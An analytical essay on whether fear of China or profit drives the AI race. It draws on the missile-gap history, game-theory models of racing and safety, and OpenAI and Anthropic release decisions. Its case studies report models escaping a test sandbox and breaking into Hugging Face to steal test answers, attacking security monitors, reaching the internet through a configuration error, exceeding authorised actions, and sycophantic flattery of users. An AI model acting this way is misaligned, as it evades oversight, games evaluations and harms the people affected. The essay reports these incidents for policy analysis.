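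China has not acted as if it were desperate to win a race either. After Washington allowed the H200 sales, Beijing made its companies seek approval to buy the chips, and according to Graylin, remarks by the American commerce secretary suggested that none had been sold by spring 2026. Beijing may have wanted to protect its own chipmakers, as a government would if it expected a long contest. In November 2026, as the Shenzhen summit approached, Washington tightened its restrictions again. Since Washington has both loosened and tightened the controls, neither fear of China nor concern for Nvidia's revenue can be the only motive for its policy.

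### What does Beijing want?

Most of the public evidence is against the claim that China would race whatever the United States did, at least for superintelligence. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* observes that people who favour racing usually make this claim. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry to help with slow growth and an ageing population. The government's economic planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity. They have not gathered the country's compute into one project, which a serious state attempt to build AGI would probably require. Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, concludes that American companies are the ones racing to AGI.

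Some evidence does point to a race. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they are aiming for AGI, and DeepSeek's chief executive has complained that his problem is the ban on advanced chips, not money, according to IT Brief UK. In 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years for AI companies, although American technology companies spend more than that on data centres in a single year. Chinese authorities have also told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the United States, which suggests that the authorities regard some of what these people know as a national secret. Graylin, who stresses how fiercely Chinese companies compete with one another, accepts that the state can direct them when it thinks vital interests are at stake.

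Public silence is poor evidence that a government has no secret programme. After Apollo 11 landed in 1969, Soviet officials denied that they had ever tried to beat the Americans to the Moon, and many people in the West believed them. The Soviets had been building a giant Moon rocket since the early 1960s, but admitted it only in 1989. American satellites had photographed the launch pad, though, and a Chinese effort to train superintelligence would need buildings and power lines of a comparable size. The lack of any visible concentration of compute is therefore better evidence against a secret Chinese programme than anything Beijing has said or left out of its plans.

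The evidence suggests that Beijing wants to be strong in AI and independent of American chips but has not bet on superintelligence. That could change quickly. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, points out that Chinese leaders also hear the speeches that American companies aim at Washington. If they came to believe that whoever falls behind in AI will be permanently subjugated, they would have strong reason to race, or to stop the Americans by attacking the chip supply in Taiwan.

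### The missile gap

Americans have overestimated a rival's progress before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, and in October it launched the satellite Sputnik on the same type of rocket. A year later American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 of these missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962, far more than the United States planned to have. Newspaper columnists printed even higher figures, and politicians called the expected Soviet lead the missile gap.

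American satellites brought back their first photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960. As the pictures accumulated, analysts lowered their estimates, and by September 1961 they thought the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles. It probably had four, and the United States had more.

Many people had gained from the error. Kennedy attacked the Eisenhower administration over the supposed missile gap in the 1960 election, which he narrowly won. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, consistently gave higher estimates of Soviet missile numbers than the Army and Navy. Senator Stuart Symington, one of the administration's loudest critics, got some of his figures from a former aide who worked for the company that made America's Atlas missile. Nikita Khrushchev, who had boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, was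 happy for Americans to believe him.

The nuclear case closely resembles AI in some respects. The people with the best access to information also stood to gain from alarm, and Rendall and his colleagues see the same pattern in the technology industry's lobbying. A rival's boasts can also mislead. A Chinese executive's promise of AGI, for example, may be aimed at investors.

But the missile gap cannot settle whether China is racing now. The Air Force had an interest in a large Soviet threat, but its estimates were wrong because the missiles did not exist, not because of that interest. Later in the 1960s, American analysts repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, as the strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974. Anyone who had learned from the missile gap to discount every warning would have been wrong for most of the following decade. A financial interest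 does not prove bad faith either. Werner thinks the race rhetoric is dangerous, but concludes from the early writings of Altman and Amodei that they really believed the first to build advanced AI would take everything.

The Kennedy administration learned within months of taking office that the missile gap did not exist, but it still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 it announced that the United States was far ahead. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the next year partly to make up the difference, and by the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The false gap was only one cause of this build-up, and historians disagree about how much it mattered. Still, a mistaken belief in a race helped to produce a real one, which is more worrying than the original error and is what Arbel and Tokson fear for AI. Once China has responded, the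 companies that warned of a race will be able to say they were right.

### What would separate the two readings?

A government that feared China would pay to protect an American lead by keeping spies out of AI laboratories and catching chip smugglers, even though these measures bring companies no revenue. Astral Codex Ten reports that the bureau responsible for stopping chip smuggling has about $50 million a year to do it, while Zuckerberg has reportedly offered a single AI researcher as much as $1 billion. The blog also says that the strictest American rule on protecting model weights from theft came from California's 2025 safety law, whose supporters mostly worried about AI escaping control. This favours the view that race talk often serves other purposes, although a slow bureaucracy can also underspend on its priorities.

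A more decisive test would be for China to offer to limit its AI development and let inspectors check. If inspectors could confirm that China was holding back, officials who race only because they expect China to race should become more willing to slow down, as in the stag hunt. Companies that use China as an excuse would look for another argument against the rules. The talks that Washington and Beijing began in 2026 have not produced such an offer, so neither group has had to respond to one.

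Private records would help most, as they did in Khong's study of officials in 1965. Government papers on the chip decisions may show whether ministers discussed Chinese capabilities or Nvidia's sales, but they will probably stay secret for decades. Company messages can come out sooner, through lawsuits and departing employees. The most useful messages would date from the days before a risky release and show whether the people in charge were worried about China or about a rival lab nearby.

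## How could the pursuit of profit make a company take too much risk?

Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, argues that profit is the real driver of the supposed arms race with China, and points to AI executives' lucrative alliance with the Trump administration. But a company can profit from a race and still be careful, because accidents are usually bad for business. The profit explanation therefore needs a reason why the ordinary commercial motives for caution would be too weak in AI. Messages showing that executives worried about a rival lab would not be enough to confirm the profit explanation.

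### Three claims about profit

People who blame profit make at least three different claims. One is that profit shapes AI products in harmful ways, for example when a chatbot makes more money by flattering its users. Another is that profit leads companies to release systems before they are safe enough. The boldest is that profit is the root of the danger, so people would have much less to fear from AI in a different kind of economy. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a company might release a dangerous model too early to make money, even though the danger comes from the technology.

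The science fiction writer Ted Chiang is the best-known source for the boldest claim, but his argument is narrower. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI told to pick strawberries that ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought technologists found this believable because they already knew technology companies, which pursue growth regardless of whether it is a good idea. Their leaders could question this, but the market does not reward them for it. He accepted that the fear of superintelligence was sincere but did not think it reflected a real threat, and he worried far more about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. He saw the runaway AI as a distorted picture of capitalism and was not predicting that profit would produce one.

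Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who now writes Astral Codex Ten, replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that corporations resemble a hypothetical superintelligence, because both pursue one goal and neglect the other things people value. Facebook's employees all know that people enjoy seeing their friends in person, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander argued that this resemblance doesn't make the fear of AI unfounded, just as fusion power isn't impossible because fusion plants would resemble stars. He also pointed out that Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had developed the worry before Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up, so it can hardly be a projection of the billionaires' habits.

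Alexander is right about the logic. If anything, the resemblance is a reason to worry more, because governments already struggle to restrain corporations, even though corporations depend on human employees who can refuse or resign.

His objection does not affect Chiang's later claim, in a 2021 podcast interview, that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". Chiang's examples were companies using technology to lay people off and cut costs. He thought people would worry much less if the whole world were run like Denmark, with universal health care and perhaps a basic income. That is convincing about unemployment, because losing a job is less frightening for someone who keeps an income and health care. But a generous welfare state would not protect anyone from a virus that a terrorist designed with the help of AI.

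The journalist Garrison Lovely takes such dangers seriously. In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a 2024 article for the socialist magazine Jacobin, he makes his economic argument under the heading "Capitalism Makes It Worse". He expects profit-maximising companies to press ahead while other people bear risks they never agreed to. This is a claim about haste, not about where the danger comes from. He also mentions glory as a motive, quoting the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who wrote that creating digital superintelligence would be the greatest intellectual achievement of all time. Lovely's 2026 book, *Obsolete*, is more concerned with work. According to Jacobin's review, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?*, Lovely treats human obsolescence as a problem of political economy and accuses a tiny, well-funded group of trying to bring it about.

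In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, published in August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier tried to sort complaints about AI. He calls it a technological problem when an AI mixes up facts or is tricked, but he treats whether AI benefits people broadly as a question of incentives. The same AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or it could lead the managers of the practice to give that doctor five times as many patients and fire four colleagues.

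Flattery is hard to place in this division. Schneier lists it as a technological problem, but he says developers choose to train models that please people, and their reason is probably commercial. His essay is good evidence that profit shapes products. He goes further by arguing that pausing AI research, or having the government screen frontier models, treats a social problem as a technological one. Whether he is right about screening depends on whether companies would hold back a dangerous model without it.

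### What the company counts

A hypothetical company worth $500 billion would earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a new model now instead of testing it for another six months. Early release also carries a 1 per cent chance of an accident that does $10 trillion of harm. The company cannot lose more than it has, so its expected loss is 1 per cent of $500 billion, or $5 billion. It releases the model and expects to be $5 billion better off. Society's expected loss is 1 per cent of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. Users also benefit from getting the model early, but they would have to gain about $90 billion, on top of the company's $10 billion, for the release to be worthwhile overall.

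Part of the gap between $5 billion and $100 billion could be an ordinary externality. If the company did not legally have to pay for harm to strangers, it might lose only some customers and some reputation, and its expected loss would be below $5 billion. Better liability law could correct that. But no law can make a company with $500 billion pay $10 trillion. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay all the damages it owes. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, notes that the victims then bear the remaining losses, and that the company has little reason to care about harm beyond what it could pay.

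The cap on losses also leads the company to spend too little on safety. If a better test cut the chance of the accident from 1 per cent to half a per cent, it would be worth $50 billion to society but only $2.5 billion to the company. The company would therefore refuse to pay $3 billion for it. It would make the same decision whether the accident did $1 trillion of harm or $100 trillion.

For this company, early release is profitable on average if the chance of disaster is below 2 per cent (10 ÷ 500). For society, leaving aside what users gain, it would be worthwhile only if the chance were below 0.1 per cent (10 ÷ 10,000). A start-up worth $50 billion that stood to earn the same $10 billion would accept a chance of up to 20 per cent, because it has less to lose. Managers could make these choices without being greedy or careless, just by weighing the company's gains against its losses, as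 their shareholders expect.

A government that screened models before release would be correcting this mistake. Schneier's distinction between problems with the technology and problems with incentives is useful, but screening involves both. The examiners would look for faults in the technology, and they would be needed because the company's incentives are wrong.

### Adding a rival

Suppose the company has a rival of the same size with a similar model. If only one releases early, it earns $10 billion and the other loses $12 billion of its existing business. If both release early, each earns $6 billion. Each release brings a separate chance of disaster, and a disaster would ruin both companies, whichever caused it. The table gives one company's expected result, in billions of dollars.

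| What the two companies do | Each release has a 1% chance of disaster | Each release has a 3% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 |
| This company releases, the rival waits | +5 | −5 |
| This company waits, the rival releases | −17 | −27 |
| Both release | −4 | −24 |

When the danger is 1 per cent, each company does better by releasing, whether or not its rival does. Both therefore release and expect to lose $4 billion, although both would have been better off waiting, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Society's expected loss is now almost $200 billion. When the danger is 3 per cent, the game is a stag hunt, because each company will do whatever it expects its rival to do. Above about 3.7 per cent, a company would wait even if its rival released.

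So the fear of ruin can restrain companies without government help. But in this example it has no effect until the danger reaches 2 per cent, 20 times what society would accept.

A rival also complicates the decision for a company that cares about everyone's losses and not just its own. Without a rival, such a company would wait, because the $10 billion it would earn is less than the $100 billion of expected harm. If the rival is certain to release, the company has to consider only the harm that its own release would add. If both models have the same flaw and the rival's will cause the disaster anyway, the company's release adds no harm, and it might as well earn the money. But if each model has a separate 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the company's release still adds about $99 billion of expected harm. Companies often defend a risky decision by saying that someone else would have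 done the same. That defence is reasonable only if the other company really would have, and if a second release makes matters no worse.

### What the race models show

Economists have reached similar results with much more general assumptions. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can speed up or pause at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms race if this risk is low, only restraint can last if it is high, and either outcome is possible in between. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research advances faster and when the firms care more about future profits.

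Fudenberg and Koh's result counts against the idea that profit always leads to recklessness. But in their model a disaster costs the firms only their own profits, so the firms may race at a level of danger that would be disastrous for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms gave some weight to other people's losses.

The best-known model of an AI race, in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), does not include money. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster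 at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's ability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε* ÷ *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also runs an extra risk of *ε* in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are 1 in *n*. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

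*s* × *e* ÷ *μ* = 1 ÷ *n*, and therefore *s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A higher *μ* increases safety, because differences in ability then decide the race and a team gains little by taking risks.

The next table applies the model's formulas with *μ* set at 2. It gives the chance that the race ends in disaster.

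| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any ability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about ability makes the race more dangerous because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead. But if ability matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer when all the teams know one another's ability than when each knows only its own. Adding teams can sometimes make the race safer too, if ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom beats many others.

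This result may not be an argument against companies being open about their progress, because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety only once. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep watching and responding to each other, and secrecy makes restraint harder for them because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), which models races between states, finds that public information is usually safer than private information, except when even a small lead is likely to decide the race. AI companies release new systems every few months and test one another's products, so the models with repeated decisions seem closer to their situation. That would change if one company expected its next system to settle the race.

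Schneier wants governments to enforce antitrust law strongly, partly to keep AI from concentrating power. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a recent model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. Breaking up the largest AI companies might therefore reduce the power that worried Chiang but increase the haste that worries Lovely. The same paper divides a company's reasons for racing into impatience for profits, disregard for harm to others, and competition with rivals. Liability law mainly addresses harm to others, so even a perfect liability law would leave some pressure to race.

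### When safer technology increases the danger

Making AI safer can worsen these conflicts if it leads a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Suppose the hypothetical company has no rival and its model has a 3 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The company holds the model back, because any risk above 2 per cent is against its own interests. Researchers then halve the risk to 1.5 per cent, so the company releases the model, and society's expected loss rises from nothing to $150 billion. If the researchers had cut the risk to 0.01 per cent, the expected loss would have been only $1 billion, less than the company would earn.

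*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models this effect with two rival states. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait and learn more. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −*e* if it loses, and both states get −1 if there is a disaster.

In one example, Stafford and colleagues set enmity at 0.3 and have one state start ahead. If deploying the most powerful version has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster, both states always deploy it. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind may hold back, and above 20 per cent the leader may too. A safety improvement that cuts the risk of each deployment from 21 to 16 per cent can therefore make the race more likely to end in disaster, though larger improvements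 reduce the overall risk. Safety research is also more likely to help when the rivals are bitter enemies, because they would have used the dangerous version anyway.

Safety research is still worth doing, because a technology can't become usable without becoming safer. But the model gives a good reason to combine research with a rule about release. If a regulator had forbidden the hypothetical company to release anything with more than a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster, halving the risk from 3 per cent would have done no harm, because 1.5 per cent would still have been too high for release.

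The models in *Racing to the Precipice* and *Safety Not Guaranteed* don't depend on anyone wanting money. The prize could be power or prestige, as long as losing is bad enough to make people cut corners. Stafford and colleagues focus on states but mention that technology firms face similar pressures, and Fudenberg and Koh, who write about firms, think their results might apply to the United States and China. The models therefore support the claim that competition leads to early release, but they can't show that profit is the root of the danger, because they would predict the same behaviour from armies or university departments.

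### What makes companies careful

Most companies that sell dangerous things, such as cars and ladders, work hard to make them safe. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, explain why in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Customers avoid products they think are unsafe or pay less for them, accidents damage a company's reputation, and injured people sue. A company that expects to deal with the same customers, courts and regulators for many years has good reason to invest in safety.

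Customers can exert this pressure only if they can judge how safe a product is. Few can judge the safety of an AI model, and even its developer may not know how safe it is. Business customers are in a better position than individuals. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells access to its model to competing firms, and assumes those firms bear all the costs of safety failures. The developer may still invest in safety because its customers are willing to pay for a safer model. This could work well for a bank that wants a chatbot not to mislead its clients, but it would do little for people who never deal with the bank. Where customers enjoy flattery, their preferences make the product worse.

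Many of the people an unsafe product harms are not its customers. Askell and colleagues give the example of a faulty car brake, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver. With AI, these people may be much more numerous and harder to identify. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) argues that AI developers do not bear the consequences of harms spread across society, such as the manipulation of public debate. A person misled by a thousand pieces of AI-generated text will not know whom to blame, so fear of lawsuits or a damaged reputation will do little to deter the developer.

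Liability works better when a victim can trace a serious injury to a particular company. Another Lawfare article argues that the threat of lawsuits can make AI developers safer, but that regulation would be better if governments could have only one.

Compulsory insurance could in principle make the company take society's losses into account. If the hypothetical company had to insure against the full $10 trillion loss, an insurer that knew the risk would charge at least $100 billion, and the company would not pay that to earn $10 billion. But nobody could sell such a policy, because the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have less than $1 trillion of capital between them. Governments solved a smaller version of this problem for nuclear plants by capping liability and making operators share the cost of accidents. For more ordinary harms, *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*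 points out that insurers cannot set prices until governments have decided who is liable for what.

Askell and colleagues do not claim that a race to the bottom is inevitable. Being first is not always an advantage, because a company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's mistakes and research. They regard a company that cares only about profit as a worst case. Real companies employ people who care whether their products hurt anyone, and treating companies as if they cared only about money may encourage them to behave that way.

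They think companies are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust one another and would lose little by taking care when others do not. Suppose the hypothetical rivals' customers had signed long contracts, so that a company that waited would lose only $2 billion of business instead of $12 billion. When the danger is 3 per cent, it would then wait even if its rival released. Some companies do cooperate voluntarily, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds little evidence on whether the safety measures that several leading developers have adopted work over the long term.

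### Money from investors

A company that finances itself can choose to grow slowly, but frontier developers can't easily do so because they have to pay for chips, electricity and researchers long before a new model earns anything. Lovely notes that the three leading laboratories of the time, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, all began as independent organisations with a mission. By early 2024, Google owned DeepMind, Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon had together invested up to $6 billion in Anthropic.

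A developer at one leading laboratory told Lovely that its leaders sought profit mainly to raise funds, since they expected AI to make money unnecessary. But the investors then pressed for profit. If this is accurate, profit can drive a company's decisions even when its leaders care more about something else. Sam Altman said in 2021 that OpenAI's founders had been very nervous about creating an incentive for unlimited profit.

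The need to raise money can make a company accept much more risk when it decides whether to release a model. Suppose that if the hypothetical company waits, there is a 10 per cent chance that its investors will refuse to pay for the next model and the company will fail. Waiting now has an expected cost of $50 billion (10 per cent of $500 billion), on top of the $10 billion it gives up. The company will therefore release the model unless the chance of disaster is above 12 per cent, up from 2 per cent before. It may sincerely believe that it has no choice, and it may be right that caution would put it out of business.

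*Why We Fear AI*, a book critical of capitalism, makes this a general rule. It argues that the heads of companies must pursue profit because the market will replace them if they don't. It also suggests that people who speculate about superintelligent AI are often describing AI in the service of capital, which takes Chiang's idea further. The rule is too strict, since some founders keep control of their companies even when they displease investors. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the votes at Meta. But even a founder with that much control may need outside money to build the next data centre.

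Investors differ in how much risk they should want a developer to take. A venture capital fund that puts $1 billion into a developer can lose no more than that billion but might make many times as much, so it has reason to favour a gamble. A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies would lose money on nearly all of them if an AI accident did $10 trillion of harm. Its interests are much closer to society's, but it usually has little say in when a model is released.

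## What do the AI companies' own decisions show?

Companies rarely publish their reasons for a release, so outsiders have to infer their motives from what they knew at the time, what they stood to gain, and how they explained themselves, especially in private. Judged this way, several decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic look like responses to pressure from investors and rivals. But anyone who attributes the companies' decisions to profit also has to explain why both stopped valuable work because of safety problems in the second half of 2026.

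### OpenAI's search for capital

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit so that it would not have to earn a return for shareholders. From the start, they were thinking about an American competitor, Google. In May 2015, Altman had emailed Musk that if advanced AI was coming anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and asked about starting "a Manhattan Project for AI". The email became public through a lawsuit Musk later brought against OpenAI. Altman had little reason to expect outsiders to read it, so it is better evidence of his thinking than a speech would be.

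OpenAI began as a nonprofit, but donations could not pay for the computing it needed. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. The nonprofit's board still controlled the company. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Many employees had a financial reason to want him back, because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, but they may have had other reasons too.

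Investors then asked OpenAI to become a more conventional company. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could demand their money back if it did not convert within two years. The Japanese firm SoftBank, which led a $40 billion investment the following March, could have reduced the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not converted by the end of that year. OpenAI said in December 2024 that it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted ordinary shares. It compared itself with other large companies investing heavily in AI and did not give China as a reason.

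OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, and the nonprofit foundation has appointed the corporation's directors. A safety committee can stop a release, but investors' returns are no longer capped.

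OpenAI's motive for removing the cap on investors' returns is unusually clear, because the company said it needed capital and investors wrote the change into their contracts. The effect on risk is much less clear. Removing the cap gives investors more to gain from a gamble, but no particular model became more dangerous because of it.

### A model that people liked too much

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version praised users for almost anything, including a decision to stop taking medication, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

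In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025) adds that people who had this version in trials were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day.

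When the testers' doubts conflicted with the figures on what users liked, OpenAI followed the figures, which also predicted how much people would use the product. This could have happened without anyone at OpenAI intending to sell flattery, since a thumbs-up is also a reasonable sign that an answer helped. The decision is good evidence that commercial measures shape AI products in harmful ways, but it provides little evidence about catastrophic risk. Competition with China played no visible part.

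OpenAI gave up some of those extra visits by quickly withdrawing the update, but it did so after users had mocked the update in public. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people missed the older model that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

### A pledge that depended on rivals

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on.

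Anthropic still considered AI dangerous. A month earlier its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a long essay on the risks of AI. Quartz notes that he described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap". Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) had already reported in December that the company had hired a law firm to prepare for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, while a private funding round valued it at $300 billion.

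Kaplan makes the familiar argument that a careful company only loses the market to a careless one. Whether that is true depends on how dangerous the models are. In the earlier example of two rivals whose releases each carry a 3 per cent chance of disaster, each will pause if it is sure the other will, so an unconditional promise from one would restrain both. A promise to pause only when ahead gives the other company no such assurance, and if two companies are level and both follow that rule, neither will pause. If the chance of disaster were 1 per cent, though, the rival would release anyway, and an unconditional promise would only hurt the company that made it.

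Anthropic did not always put money first. Within days of changing its policy, it held out against the Pentagon in a dispute over the use of Claude, risking a contract worth up to $200 million. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have given in, although the refusal also won Anthropic admirers and new users.

### Pauses after the break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. As Lovely recounts in *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know*, two models escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained the answers to the test. Along the way, they found previously unknown flaws in both companies' software. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions during the attack.

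OpenAI responded by stopping its most advanced models from running on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays". It estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

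Meanwhile, a second problem arose when tests suggested that Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, might be able to find and exploit flaws in well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI announced its conclusion on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), having reached it only the night before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the White House voluntarily, and that the company's safety framework, first published in 2023, required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

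By September OpenAI was satisfied. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which models given very hard hacking tasks could attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56 per cent of runs without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning.

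Later in September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards,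 but that they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. The decision was commercially costly because Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 5.5, and in October OpenAI was hurrying to secure commitments from investors before Anthropic's shares went on sale. But the account rests on a newspaper report of internal tests, and OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to shelve the model, since business customers would not want one that exceeds its instructions.

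In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 31 August, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Legal risk alone would lead any well-advised company to stop tests that break into other people's computers. Pausing the training environments is better evidence of caution because it delays the next model.

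A company interested only in money could have made most of these decisions. OpenAI has not disclosed its losses from the September pause, but The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) gives figures that allow a rough estimate. OpenAI reportedly told investors in October that its revenue was running at $50 billion a year and would reach $70 billion by the end of 2026. If all of that extra $20 billion depended on new models, and the pause delayed it by 11 days, the company would lose about $600 million (20 billion × 11 ÷ 365). It was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If another escape would have cut that valuation by 1 per cent, or $12.5 billion, the pause was financially worthwhile as long as it made such an escape at least about 5 percentage points less likely.

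### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei (2026) went further than any of these pauses in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote on 12 September that the industry must improve AI models more slowly, and that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", could make the risks worse. He said he was speaking now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what agents might do. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

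His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits to the pace of progress. Third, those countries' governments would negotiate with authoritarian ones. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first. The evaluators would have desks, badges and access to staff, and could publish unfavourable findings without the company's approval. Letting others watch what Anthropic does is a real concession, but it doesn't slow the company down.

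Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released the new Opus. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) finds an explanation in the filing, where the company told investors that new models drive customers' use of its services, and so its revenue, and that continuous releases are part of staying at the frontier. Anthropic had also disclosed that, in a sample week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work.

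Wang and Soni also report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. A company could employ people who believe this and still release a model every few months, because each release may carry too little risk to deter it. If 40 releases over ten years carry a combined 10 per cent chance of disaster, and the risk is the same each time, one release carries a chance of about 0.26 per cent. That is far below the 2 per cent at which the company in the earlier example would start to hold back out of self-interest, but well above the 0.1 per cent that society should have accepted, even for a disaster much less final than extinction.

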